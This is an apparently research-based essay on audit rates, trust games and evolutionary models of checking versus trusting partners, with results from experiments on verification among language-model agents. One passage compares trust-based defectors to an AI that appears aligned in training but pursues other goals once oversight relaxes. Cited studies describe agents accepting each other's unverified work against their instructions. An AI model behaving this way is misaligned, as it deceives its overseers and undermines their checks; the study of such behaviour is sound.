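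*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that raising penalties can only help an auditor that commits to its policy first. It mentions Chinese fines for unlicensed exports of five to ten times the illicit turnover. If an exporter gains the full turnover, checking between one exporter in five and one in ten would be enough to deter violations. The paper's auditor can also vary how often it checks according to what the other side claims. For example, a purchasing agent could test batches sold as expensive high-grade steel more often than cheap ones, since a supplier has more to gain by falsely claiming the higher grade.

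Sticking to the rate is hard because it works. When the supplier is honest, every test comes back clean, so the factory's owner is paying for tests that never find anything. Cancelling them saves money immediately, while any harm comes later.

The supplier also has to know that the tests are happening. At a rate of one in ten, about 35% of runs of ten batches contain no test, and a supplier with only its own experience to go on might conclude that the buyer has stopped testing. People seem to reason like this. *Breaking bad* (Hakimov and Kajackaite, 2022) describes an online experiment in which participants cheated little both when they were promised no checks and when they knew that checks took place. But when participants didn't know which rules applied, those who went unchecked for some rounds began to cheat significantly more. The low level of cheating under the promise also shows that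 a complete lack of checks doesn't always lead to betrayal, at least among people who have been asked to be honest. A buyer that relies on deterrence should still publish its test results, including the clean ones.

A fixed budget causes a related problem. Von Stengel studies games in which an inspector has to spread a limited number of inspections over time. If a supplier knows that the buyer can afford only ten tests, it can cheat without risk once it has seen the tenth. The buyer can avoid this by deciding at random, separately for each batch, whether to test it, and accepting that the total number of tests will vary.

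Another solution is to have the checking done by someone who gains from finding faults. In Rauhut and Junker's model, the rate of cheating equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch. A testing agent that earned 400 per bad batch instead of 40 would keep testing until cheating fell to one batch in 400. It would also have a reason to report faults that weren't there. Agarwal and colleagues used a third program to adjust the rewards of both the answering program and the auditor as they learned, and reported up to 52% fewer hallucinations (confident but wrong answers) on programming tasks. The researchers controlled both programs' rewards, but a buyer controls only its own agent's.

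### Missed faults and uncollectable penalties

Real tests miss some faults. If a test finds a fault with probability d, the rule for mistakes becomes dqL > ε and the deterrent rate becomes g/(d(g + f)). With d = 0.8, the buyer in the first example has to test one batch in eight instead of one in ten. With g = 90 and f = 90, a test that misses more than half of all faults can't deter cheating even if the buyer tests every batch.

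*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of auditing a company that holds personal data. An auditor inspects 8 of the company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The auditor therefore has a 32% chance of catching any given fault in one audit, and a 69% chance over three annual audits. The book recommends improving detection, or the choice of what to inspect, over adding auditors. Its figures only partly support this, because perfect detection would raise the 32% to 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. Better detection is worth choosing over more inspections only if it costs much less, as it may when software does the checking.

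The 69% figure also assumes that the fault lasts for three years and that each audit has an independent chance of finding it. The first assumption fails for a single batch of bad bolts, which is used only once. The second fails if a supplier learns what the laboratory measures and chooses a cheap steel that passes. In that case d is close to zero for those batches, although it may still be 0.8 for honest mistakes.

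Penalties are an even weaker point for software. Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the gain, so nobody certain of an audit would cheat. That may not hold for a software supplier that can take the money and return under a new identity. If the buyer can collect the penalty of 90 only one time in ten, the effective penalty f is 9 and the deterrent rate rises from 10% to 53%. If the buyer can never collect, the formula gives p = 1, and the supplier loses nothing by trying to cheat even when it is always audited.

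Copying has a similar effect. An operator could run 20 copies of its supplier agent under different names. If the buyer's only penalty is to stop trading with a copy it catches, the operator loses a twentieth of its business. A low audit rate therefore offers little protection against such an operator unless the buyer can identify it or holds a deposit.

### Do people buy information about their partners?

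In *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011) charged players in a simplified trust game for looking up a partner's record. An investor could keep 35 points or invest them, which produced 100 points for the trustee. The trustee could then return 45 and keep 55, or keep all 100. Students played in groups of six, three in each role, and drew new anonymous partners every round. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

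In some games, investors knew nothing about their partner's past. In others, they saw the partner's record in the current game for free. In a third kind, they could buy that record for 2 points (one cent). Trustees never learned whether an investor had looked.

The theory resembles the inspection game. If every trustee returned the money, nobody would need to buy records, but if nobody bought records, trustees could safely keep the money. Duffy and colleagues calculate that in the most efficient equilibrium, investors buy records 56.3% of the time and trustees keep the money 5.7% of the time. The 5.7% is again ε/L, the price of a record divided by the investor's possible loss (2/35).

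In the six sessions where records had a price, investors bought them only 24.5% of the time. Of the 36 participants, 17 never bought one and nine bought one more than half the time. When investors didn't buy a record, they still invested 72% of the time. Despite the infrequent checking, trustees returned the money 88% of the time, which was not significantly below the predicted 94%. Investors invested and trustees returned the money in about 35% of pairings without records, 78% with free records and 65% with priced ones.

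On these figures, investors bought too few records. Trustees kept the money 12% of the time, so an investor who didn't check a trustee's record lost about 4.3 points on average from misplaced trust, while a record cost 2 points. A record can't perfectly predict what a trustee will do next, so it was worth somewhat less than 4.3 points, but probably still more than its price.

The trustees' honesty is harder to explain. So few investors looked that, if all the others had invested, a trustee who always kept the money could have expected about 402 points in an average game, compared with 275 for always returning it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that whether information is available may matter more than what it contains. That would fit deterrence, which depends on what a partner expects. The trustees didn't know how rarely investors looked, though they might have guessed, since players changed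 roles between games.

The evidence is limited because the priced records always came last, after participants had played with free ones, and the results differed widely between sessions. In one session, investors bought only one record in 75 opportunities and trustees returned 99% of investments. In another, trustees returned only 63% and investors bought records a third of the time, perhaps because people check more when they have reason to be suspicious. The stakes were also tiny, since an investor who trusted the wrong partner lost 17.5 cents.

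## Can agents that stop checking survive partners who exploit trust?

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2021) uses a mathematical model to study how agents that reduce their checking fare against partners that build a good record in order to cheat later. Perret and colleagues later extended the model to milder games and to agents that make mistakes. Agents that reduced their checking did well in most of the conditions studied, provided they never stopped checking altogether.

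In a repeated game, an agent that betrays its partner loses that partner's future cooperation, whereas a supplier caught by the buyer under the one-round audit rule loses a fixed amount.

### Five strategies

Pairs of agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent must pay ε to learn whether its partner cooperated in a given round. This check comes too late to prevent the loss in that round and can only limit further losses, whereas the laboratory tests in the bolt trade catch a bad batch before the factory uses it. The agents use five strategies.

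| Strategy | How it plays | When it pays for checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates | Never |
| Unconditional defector | Always defects | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat until it trusts its partner, then cooperates | Every round at first, then with probability p |
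| Trust-based defector | Plays tit-for-tat until its partner trusts it, then defects | Every round until it starts defecting |

A trust-based cooperator begins to trust its partner once it has seen θ more cooperative moves than defections, where θ is the trust threshold. With θ = 3, this takes three rounds if the partner cooperates every time. If a later check reveals a defection, the agent goes back to tit-for-tat and checks every round for the rest of the game.

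The trust-based defector knows exactly when its partner will start checking less often, because it switches at the same threshold. Han and colleagues describe this as the worst case for the cooperator. A real supplier would have to work out the threshold from the buyer's behaviour, and they advise trusting agents not to reveal information that would help. A buyer can still publish test results to deter cheating, since it can tell suppliers that it makes random checks without saying when it will start making fewer.

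### A 50-round example

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the bolt trade, with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. Let the game last r = 50 rounds, with θ = 3 and ε = 0.25. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout but pay for a check every round, so each earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 a round. Two trust-based cooperators check in the first θ rounds and in a share p of the rest. Each earns

1 − [θ + p(r − θ)]ε/r

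With p = 0.25, this comes to about 0.93.

When a trust-based cooperator meets a trust-based defector, its earnings depend on how long it takes to notice the betrayal. On average, the defector exploits it for n rounds, where

n = [1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)]/p

In an endless game, n would be 1/p. The expression in square brackets allows for the chance that the game ends before the cooperator checks. If p = 0, the defector exploits its partner in all r − θ remaining rounds. The formulas that Perret and colleagues give for the two players' average earnings can then be written as

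defector: [θ(1 − ε) + nT]/r

cooperator: [θ(1 − ε) + nS − (r − θ − n)ε]/r

Both players earn 1 − ε in each of the first θ rounds. For the next n rounds, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. After that, both defect and earn nothing from the game, and the cooperator also checks every round, which lowers its payoff.

| Checking rate after trust (p) | Earnings of two trust-based cooperators | Rounds of exploitation | Defector's earnings against a cooperator | Cooperator's earnings against a defector |
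|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 4 | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 21 | 0.68 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 47 | 1.46 | −0.43 |

Among trust-based cooperators, a defector earns more than its partners only in the last row. At p = 0.25, it gains 1.5 a round for about four rounds and then nothing for the other 43, when cooperating would have earned it 0.93 a round. Defectors and cooperators earn the same when cooperators check about once every 52 rounds. Going from one check in 25 rounds to none would save a cooperator only 0.47 over the whole game, but it would raise the defector's total earnings from about 34 to 73.

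Most of the cooperator's loss at p = 0.25 comes from checking its partner after it discovers the betrayal. Over the 50 rounds, it earns 2.25 while building trust, loses 2 to the defector, and then loses 10.75 by checking a partner that always defects. A purchasing agent that could switch suppliers would avoid most of that last loss, but the model's agents have to play every round.

A longer trial period does little to stop a defector that knows when the trial ends. If θ rises from 3 to 10, trust-based cooperators earn 0.90 among themselves instead of 0.93, and the defector waits seven more rounds before exploiting its partner for about four rounds. The checks that continue after the trial protect the cooperator more than the initial ones do.

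### How strategies spread

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which assumes that successful strategies spread because others copy them, not that agents reason their way to the best strategy. In the bolt trade, for example, owners of purchasing agents might copy the settings of a more profitable competitor.

The population has 100 agents, and each one's earnings are its average against all the others. An agent earning f_A then looks at another earning f_B, and copies its strategy with probability

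1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

The parameter β determines how much earnings affect whether one player copies another. At 0, the chance of copying is always 50%. Both papers mostly use 0.1, so small differences in earnings have only a slight effect. In the 50-round example, a tit-for-tat player earning 0.75 has a 50.4% chance of copying a trust-based cooperator earning 0.93.

This slight advantage adds up over many comparisons. A single trust-based cooperator with p = 0.25 has a 2.1% chance of eventually taking over a population of tit-for-tat players, while a single tit-for-tat player has a 0.4% chance of taking over a population of trust-based cooperators. With random copying, either would have a 1% chance.

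Occasionally an agent switches to a strategy that no other agent is using. If these switches are rare, one strategy usually takes over the population before the next switch. The researchers can then calculate the share of time the population spends with each strategy, which they report as that strategy's frequency.

Under these rules, an unconditional cooperator among trust-based cooperators earns 1 a round while the others earn 0.93, because everyone cooperates with it and it never gives up any payoff to check its partners. It has a 1.4% chance of taking over, again better than random. But once everybody cooperates unconditionally, a single unconditional defector earns 1.5 a round and has a 5% chance of taking over. An agent that trusts unconditionally is therefore protected by other agents' checks, and loses that protection if enough agents copy it.

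Trust-based defectors can also persist once they are common. At p = 0.25, trust-based cooperators earn more than these defectors only if at least 26 of the 100 agents are cooperators, and at p = 0.04 the minimum rises to 56. At p = 0, the defectors earn more however many cooperators there are.

### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Han and colleagues used a harsher game than the one in the example, with T = 2 and S = −1, and varied the cost of checking. When checking was free, the population spent most of its time playing tit-for-tat or trust-based cooperation. As the cost rose, tit-for-tat quickly became rarer. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy up to a cost of about 0.3, above which unconditional defection became the most common.

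Adding the two trust-based strategies to the other three increased cooperation at every cost tested, most of all at moderate to high costs, where tit-for-tat does badly. The comparison was slightly unfavourable to trust because one of the two added strategies is an exploiter. If strategies were copied at random, adding these two would have reduced the share of cooperative strategies from two in three to three in five. Perret and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis.

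An intermediate checking rate worked best, unless checking was free, in which case the agent might as well check every round. Trust-based cooperators that checked too often wasted money. Those that checked too rarely lost out to tit-for-tat when checking was cheap, to trust-based defectors at intermediate costs, and to unconditional defectors when checking was expensive.

Trust even reduced cooperation when checks required few resources and trusting agents rarely used them. Careless trust let trust-based defectors spread, whereas tit-for-tat would have contained defection if trust-based strategies had not been available. The model therefore supports trust mainly as a way to avoid resource-intensive checks. If software makes checking nearly effortless, agents have much less to gain from reducing it.

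### Milder games

Some joint projects don't strongly tempt partners to betray each other. Perret and colleagues create two milder games by keeping R = 1 and P = 0 and changing T and S.

In a snowdrift game, T > R > S > P. Suppose snow blocks the only road to two factories. Each would rather the other cleared it, but clearing it alone is still better than leaving it blocked. In a stag hunt, R > T > P > S. Suppose two firms can each buy compatible scheduling software. Each gains most if both buy it. A firm that doesn't buy gains a little from seeing its partner's schedule, but one that buys alone loses money. Neither firm does better by betraying a cooperative partner, so the danger is that each holds back because it expects the other to.

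Trust-based cooperation was common in all three games over a wide range of checking costs. Unconditional cooperators almost disappeared in the prisoner's dilemma, but they were common in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, where defectors can't drive them out so easily. In a stag hunt with T = 0.5, a defector among unconditional cooperators earns 0.5, while they earn about 1. In a snowdrift game with S = 0.3, a defector earns more than the cooperators at first. But once almost everyone defects, an unconditional cooperator earns 0.3 and defectors earn almost nothing, so cooperation can spread again.

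This also explains why the trust-based strategies had little effect on the overall level of cooperation in the milder games. In the stag hunt, agents that check help cooperation start, and unconditional cooperators can then replace them and save the resources that checking uses. Perret and colleagues infer that reducing the resources needed for checks would increase cooperation less in such games than in the prisoner's dilemma. Unconditional trust can therefore be sensible for two firms with no reason to betray each other, provided they have judged the game correctly. If one of them finds a way to profit from betrayal, the game is no longer a stag hunt, and an agent that never checks will not detect the change.

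### Overlooking mistakes

Perret and colleagues also gave agents a small probability of mistakenly doing the opposite of what their strategy required. Trust-based cooperators didn't notice mistakes in rounds they didn't check, so they avoided some of the cycles of retaliation that a single mistake starts between tit-for-tat players.

Suppose an otherwise honest partner defects by mistake in 2% of rounds. Over the 47 rounds after the trial period, an agent that checks every round has a 61% chance of seeing at least one mistake. That chance falls to 21% if the agent checks each round with probability p = 0.25, and to 4% if p = 0.04. An agent that checks less often is therefore less likely to start a feud over a mistake.

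Mistakes made trust-based cooperation less common and unconditional defection more common, but trust-based cooperators remained frequent when agents erred 5% of the time. Error rates of up to 10% did not weaken trust's contribution to cooperation in any of the three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust contributed most at error rates of 2% to 3%. In the stag hunt, trust increased cooperation only when agents made mistakes.

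Perret and colleagues then lowered p from 0.25 to 0.04, which increased cooperation in the snowdrift and stag-hunt games but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. The worked example suggests why. With T = 1.5, lowering p lets a defector exploit its partner for 21 rounds instead of four. With T = 0.5, as in the stag hunt above, a trust-based defector would earn only about 0.5 a round even if its partner never checked again, compared with nearly 1 for cooperating. Checking more often in that game would cost money and reveal honest mistakes without deterring any profitable defection.

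Overlooking mistakes helps by avoiding retaliation, but only if the mistakes themselves do limited harm. In the example, an accidental defection lowers the other player's payoff by 1.5 and has no further effect unless somebody reacts. A bad batch of crane bolts, however, may do far more damage than a feud with the supplier. In that case, the buyer should test the bolts and respond to honest mistakes without retaliating, for instance by rejecting the batch but continuing to trade. The model's agents can't do this, because they learn from a check only that the partner defected, and they react to a mistake as they would to a betrayal.

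### High stakes and short relationships

A trust-based defector loses its partner's cooperation when it is caught, so exploitation is more attractive in shorter relationships. In the example, with one check in 25, a defector earns 0.68 a round over 50 rounds, compared with 0.98 for cooperating. Over 20 rounds at the same checking rate, it earns 1.05, compared with 0.95 for cooperating.

Han and colleagues varied the length of the game and its importance, γ. They multiplied all four payoffs by γ and kept the cost of a check at 0.25. In 20-round games with p = 0.25, the winning strategy changed as γ rose. At γ = 0.1, checks cost more than cooperation was worth, and unconditional defection was the most common strategy. Trust-based cooperation did best at intermediate values. At γ = 1,000, it almost vanished, and trust-based defection was by far the most common strategy.

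Trust-based cooperators were more frequent in longer games, of 50 or 100 rounds, and did well over a wider range of stakes. They remained the most common strategy even at high stakes if the game was long enough. Han and colleagues explain that one successful betrayal gains a lot when the stakes are high, and that in a short game cooperators don't have enough rounds to make up for the loss.

Even at γ = 1,000 and 20 rounds, a trust-based defector earns only about 547 a round against a trust-based cooperator, while two cooperators earn about 1,000 each. The defector earns the most, about 1,850 a round, against unconditional cooperators. Checking takes so small a share of these payoffs that agents that check earn almost exactly as much as agents that don't, so unconditional cooperators can replace trust-based ones almost by chance and become common.

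Once trust-based defectors have taken over, the length of the game determines how easily others can replace them. In a 20-round game, a lone tit-for-tat player earns about 50 less per round than the defectors around it. With β = 0.1, a defector that compares itself with that player has less than a 1% chance of copying it. In a 100-round game, the gap is about 10 and the chance is about 26%, so tit-for-tat can spread and cooperation can recover. The result at high stakes therefore depends on how strongly agents respond to large differences in earnings, as well as on how much they gain from betrayal. It also means that agents that trust unconditionally endanger other trusting agents, because they support the exploiters.

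The definition of importance also limits the kinds of stakes the result covers. Multiplying all the payoffs by γ raises both the buyer's possible loss and the supplier's gain from cheating, as a larger contract would. The result doesn't cover using the same bolts in a crane instead of an office shelf, which raises only the buyer's loss. The stakes also stay the same throughout each game, so a supplier can't earn trust on cheap orders and then cheat on an expensive one. A later section examines that strategy.

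In short games at very high stakes, adding the trust-based strategies raised the rate of cooperation even though trust-based cooperators were almost absent. The increase came from trust-based defectors, which, unlike unconditional defectors, cooperate for the first θ rounds. A rising rate of cooperation may therefore come only from exploiters that are still earning trust.

### What the model leaves out

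Han and colleagues tried trust thresholds of 5 and 10, and values of β from 0.05 to 1, and found broadly similar patterns, though stronger selection restricted trust to cases where checking reduced payoffs only slightly. But θ and p are fixed within each population, so agents can't adjust them in response to experience.

If agents could adjust p, competition would probably reduce it. When nearly everyone is honest, an agent that checks one round in 25 earns 0.98 and one that checks one in four earns 0.93, so others would tend to copy the agent that checks less. This could continue until checks were so rare that betraying a partner earned more than cooperating. Perret and colleagues suggest that exploiters might instead push agents toward longer trial periods and more checks. They leave the question of which values would emerge to future work.

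Some evidence suggests that people use a similar strategy. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment that Goeschl and Jarke ran with 152 people, in which some players had to pay for information. Those players checked mainly in the early rounds but trusted their partners as much as players who could see everything for free. This supports the idea of checking early and relaxing later, but it doesn't show that the players chose a safe rate of checking for the later rounds.

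The model's exploiters are also rather simple. Once a trust-based defector starts to defect, it never cooperates again, even after its partner has noticed. If it instead resumed cooperating as soon as it saw its partner retaliate, the partner, playing tit-for-tat, would do the same, and after two bad rounds they would cooperate for the rest of the game. In the 50-round example with p = 0.25, such a defector would earn about 0.95 a round, even if watching for retaliation reduced its payoff. Trust-based cooperators earn slightly less among themselves, 0.93, so the defector could spread among them. Its victim would earn about 0.64, partly because it would keep checking every round.

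A cooperator could discourage this by refusing to cooperate again after a betrayal, but it would also end a good relationship over one honest mistake. Han and colleagues left out this unforgiving strategy, along with more generous versions of tit-for-tat, and say that a larger set of strategies might change the outcome.

Cleverer exploiters matter for AI in particular. Perret and colleagues compare the trust-based defector to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues different ones after release, when oversight has relaxed. They propose fitting the model's payoffs to experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. A system that can hide its goals during training might also be able to time its betrayals, or to behave well for a while after its overseers become suspicious. Neither version of the model includes such an exploiter.

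A follow-up study, *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), drops the rule that lost trust never returns. It models users and developers of AI systems as two separate populations. Users decide whether to adopt a system and how often to check it. Developers either pay an extra cost, c, to make their systems safe, or release unsafe ones and face an official penalty, v. A trusting user that discovers unsafe behaviour goes back to constant checking but can learn to trust again. Another type of user stops adopting the system after several bad experiences, then checks only occasionally to see whether it has improved.

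The population can settle into one of three states. In the first, developers release unsafe systems and users reject them. In the second, users widely adopt unsafe systems. In the third, users adopt safe systems. This third state requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checks easy enough for users to make at least occasionally. Bashir and colleagues found support for these results using agents that learned by trial and error instead of copying one another.

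Under their payoffs, checking alone may not be enough to keep developers safe. Suppose a developer earns 4 a round from each user that adopts its system, safety costs 1 a round, the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.5 a round, and there are 50 rounds. A safe developer averages 3 a round from every user that adopts. An unsafe one averages 3.5 from users that never check, but only 0.07 from those that do, because they leave after the first round. Releasing unsafe systems is therefore more profitable only if more than about 85% of users never check. But while developers stay safe, users that never check save money, so their share tends to grow and can pass that threshold. With a penalty of 1.5, an unsafe developer would average only 2.5 from users that never check, so safety would be more profitable even if no users checked.

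Users in this model can regain trust, but each developer is either always safe or always unsafe throughout a game. An unsafe system therefore never improves after a user discovers it, and no developer can win back a user's trust to exploit that user again. Perret and colleagues expect that a developer who tried this might fail, because it would have to cooperate for a long time before each new betrayal, but neither study tests this.

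## Do language-model agents save effort by trusting a reliable teammate?

The agents in Han and colleagues' model have a fixed trust threshold and a fixed checking rate. An agent built on a language model usually has neither. It reads a record of what has happened so far and decides each time whether a check is worthwhile. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested whether such agents check less after working with a reliable teammate. Four of the six models did, making roughly 60% to 85% fewer checks.

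### The escape room

In Chen's game, four agents, A, B, C and D, can escape from a room only if one of them gives the correct four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. It can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other three puzzles, but not the answer itself. Each agent starts the game with four coins.

In every round, an agent can pass, check or volunteer. An agent that checks pays one coin to see another agent's puzzle, then solves it. If it gets the same answer, its name joins the list of endorsers. If it gets a different one, the puzzle has two competing answers on record. An agent that volunteers submits a password made up of recorded answers, most of which it may never have seen. A correct password frees every agent still alive, but the volunteer gets no extra reward. A wrong password kills the volunteer.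 If nobody volunteers, one living agent dies at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and dead agents score nothing.

A, B and C all ran on the model under test. Chen scripted D and chose the games in which its answer would be wrong. The other agents could only infer this when a check produced a different answer or a volunteer died. D always held the fourth puzzle, so checking that puzzle meant checking D's answer.

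These rules favour trust. Suppose an agent has four coins and nobody else is about to volunteer. It is sure of every answer except D's, which is wrong with probability q. If the agent volunteers immediately, it keeps an average of 4(1 − q) coins. If it checks D first, it has three coins left and a one-in-four chance of dying before it can volunteer, so it keeps an average of 2.25 coins. Checking is worthwhile only if D is wrong more than 44% of the time. Without the random deaths, the threshold would be 25%. For the crane bolts, where a bad batch cost 400 times as much as a test, the threshold was 0.25%.

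### A baseline without memory

Some models are cautious with everyone, so the number of checks alone doesn't measure how much an agent trusts a particular teammate. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that reasoned normally during a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. Chen ran at least 50 games with this version of each model and counted only those in which D was right.

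The agents with memory carried a running summary from one game to the next. Chen measured trust by how far their checks fell below the level without memory, which is close to the definition of trust used here. By this measure, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 trusted a reliable D more than those running on GPT-5.4-mini did, even though they checked more often. Sonnet's checks fell from 5.3 per game without memory to 2.2 with it, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 1.9 to 1.2.

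Asking the models how much they trust each other would be easier but probably misleading. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues found in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* that the correlation between the trust that models reported in questionnaires and the trust they showed in their behaviour was at best weakly positive and sometimes strongly negative.

### Learning to stop checking

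The table shows the average number of checks per game by A, B and C together, with the approximate number aimed at D in brackets. The bracketed figures are Chen's totals multiplied by the share of checks aimed at D.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 (1.2) | 1.3 (0.2) | 2.1 (0.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 (1.3) | 2.2 (0.5) | 2.2 (0.5) |
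| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.1) | 1.2 (0.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.0) | 2.8 (0.8) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 (0.3) | 1.2 (0.1) | 2.3 (0.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 (1.6) | 5.7 (1.4) | 5.2 (1.1) |

When D was reliable, the first four models checked much less than their memoryless versions, and Chen's 95% confidence intervals for these reductions exclude zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about as much as its memoryless version. GPT-5.4-mini checked slightly less, but Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether chance could explain that reduction.

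Chen interprets the reductions as trust in a proven partner. However, the bracketed figures show that most of the checks the agents gave up would have been on agents other than D. Opus made about 3.5 fewer checks per game, only one of which would have been on D. GPT-5.1 made 2.4 fewer, nearly all of which would have been on puzzles held by the other GPT-5.1 agents. Those agents also had good records, so the reductions may still reflect trust, but in the whole team rather than in D alone. One Opus agent wrote that it had stopped checking because earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern".

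Agents with memory also learn how the game usually goes, for instance that a team can often escape in the first round. Chen argues that agents were not simply learning to save coins, because their checking depended on D's record. This argument holds for Opus and GPT-5.1, but less clearly for Sonnet. Sonnet's agents made 2.20 checks per game when D was always right, and between 2.11 and 2.19 when D failed in the first game, the first two, the first three, or the first and fifth. The number rose noticeably, to 2.87, only when D failed in the fourth and fifth games.

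A further control could separate these explanations by letting agents keep their memory of the game but giving them a new D each time. Any remaining gap between a new D and a familiar one would then reflect D's own record.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) also found that memory sustains reduced checking. Wiping the agents' memory stopped them from accepting each other's unverified work in all three models tested.

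### After a failure

In the runs where D sometimes failed, the agents played 11 games. The clearest test of lost trust was the schedule in which D was right for three games and then wrong for two. On that schedule, Opus averaged 2.5 checks in the games where D was right, compared with 1.3 in the runs where D never failed. The 2.5 average includes the three games before D first failed, so the rise afterwards was probably larger.

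When D was wrong only in the first game, the models had not yet built up trust in it, but the error made them slower to do so. Over the next ten games, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked D more than they checked a perfect D, though less than they checked strangers. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked it about as much as it checked strangers. Chen found that checking declined as D kept answering correctly. When D had a clean record, the models reduced their checking within a few games, but after an early error, most had not fully done so by the end of the run.

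The models also differed in which teammates they checked after one early failure. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. The shares for Opus and Sonnet stayed at about a quarter, and Chen concludes that these two models responded by checking the whole team again.

In the table, Opus checked everyone more than it had with a perfect D, but Sonnet's behaviour barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about two more checks per game, mostly on teammates other than D. One faulty component can therefore make a team check its sound components more.

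The timing of D's failures also affected whom the agents checked, though the total number of checks stayed almost the same. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but only 24% when D failed in the first and fifth. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the agents carry trust as a kind of story, in which they conclude that D is unreliable after two failures in a row but not after two scattered ones.

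The Opus results only partly support this explanation. When D failed in two consecutive games later on, games four and five, Opus aimed 27% of its checks at D, less than when the failures were scattered. The three good games at the start may have protected D's reputation, and they also pull the average down. In the last three games of that schedule, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% at the same stage when D had failed in the first two games. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, aiming a larger share of their checks at D at the end if it had failed after a good record.

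### The price of checking too much

The next table shows how much these habits lowered the agents' scores. Scores are in coins per agent per game, with a maximum of four. The second score column is an average over the five schedules in which D failed, and the last two columns also come from those schedules.

| Model | Score, D always right | Score, D sometimes wrong | Agents surviving | Deaths because nobody volunteered |
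|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.90 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 2.18 | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.44 | 2.29 | 75% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.64 | 84% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.64 | 83% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.91 | 44% | 99% |

GPT-5.1 had the best score under every schedule and Flash the worst. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when D was reliable, but its score fell to 1.86 when D failed in games one and five. Sonnet scored lower than Gemini when D was reliable but higher when D failed. Chen concludes that no single trust policy is best.

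When D was reliable, agents that checked less scored higher, without exception. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking relatively little but still came third, because it had never checked much. The game therefore rewards low checking, whether or not an agent has grounds for it. An agent that trusted unconditionally would have done very well with this D.

Checking protected Flash from wrong passwords, which killed fewer than 1% of its agents per game, compared with about 5% of GPT-5.1's. But random elimination killed about 56% of Flash's agents and only 11% of GPT-5.1's. Flash also spent about 1.9 coins per agent on checks, while GPT-5.1 spent about 0.6. Indecision lowered Flash's score more than the spending on checks did. If Flash had survived as often as GPT-5.1 while still checking as much, its score would have risen from 0.9 to about 1.8. Checking as little as GPT-5.1, without surviving more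 often, would have raised it to about 1.5.

Chen takes Flash as a warning against rules that make AI agents check each other as much as possible. The warning applies where delay does harm, as it can during an outage, but not to a factory that can keep a batch of crane bolts in the warehouse until the lab results arrive. The experiment also doesn't prove that Flash hesitated because it didn't trust its teammates. A weaker model might check too much and struggle to decide, both for the same underlying reason.

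### Trust or updating on evidence?

An agent that checks a reliable teammate less may simply be lowering its estimate of how often that teammate is wrong. Chen replies that this may be partly true, but that trust, in behavioural terms, means acting on a partner's record. Acting on that record is also trust under the definition used here, which doesn't depend on how an agent reaches its decision.

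Chen adds that the agents weren't simply counting evidence, because they reacted differently to the same number of failures. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an agent estimates D's failure rate as (failures + 1)/(games + 2). If D fails in the first two games, the estimate averages 42% over the nine games in which D is right. If D fails in games one and five, it averages 39%, and the two estimates are identical from the sixth game onwards. Such an agent would treat the two schedules almost alike, but the share of Sonnet's checks aimed at D was more than twice as large under one schedule as under the other.

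However, the agents never saw D's failures directly. After a volunteer dies in game one, the others may check more in game two and trace the second error to D. By game five they may be checking less, and so be less able to tell who caused a new death. The two schedules contain the same number of errors but may give the agents different evidence, in which case even an agent that updated carefully would react differently to them. Chen has published the game logs, so other researchers could check how often the agents traced each error to D.

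Agents can also become less strict without good evidence. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs of agents that come to accept each other's work without the proof their instructions require.

Some models make little use of a partner's record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* by Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), small models with about three billion parameters saw five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles, so that the previously reliable one gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the peers also showed their reasoning, accuracy changed by about five percentage points at most, which suggests that the models judged the current answers and mostly ignored the record.

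### Newer models and unnecessary checks

No independent team appears to have repeated the escape-room experiment. Chen's paper builds on Chen's earlier preprint, *Trust under fire* (May 2026), and cites it for the observation that agents check too much after a failure.

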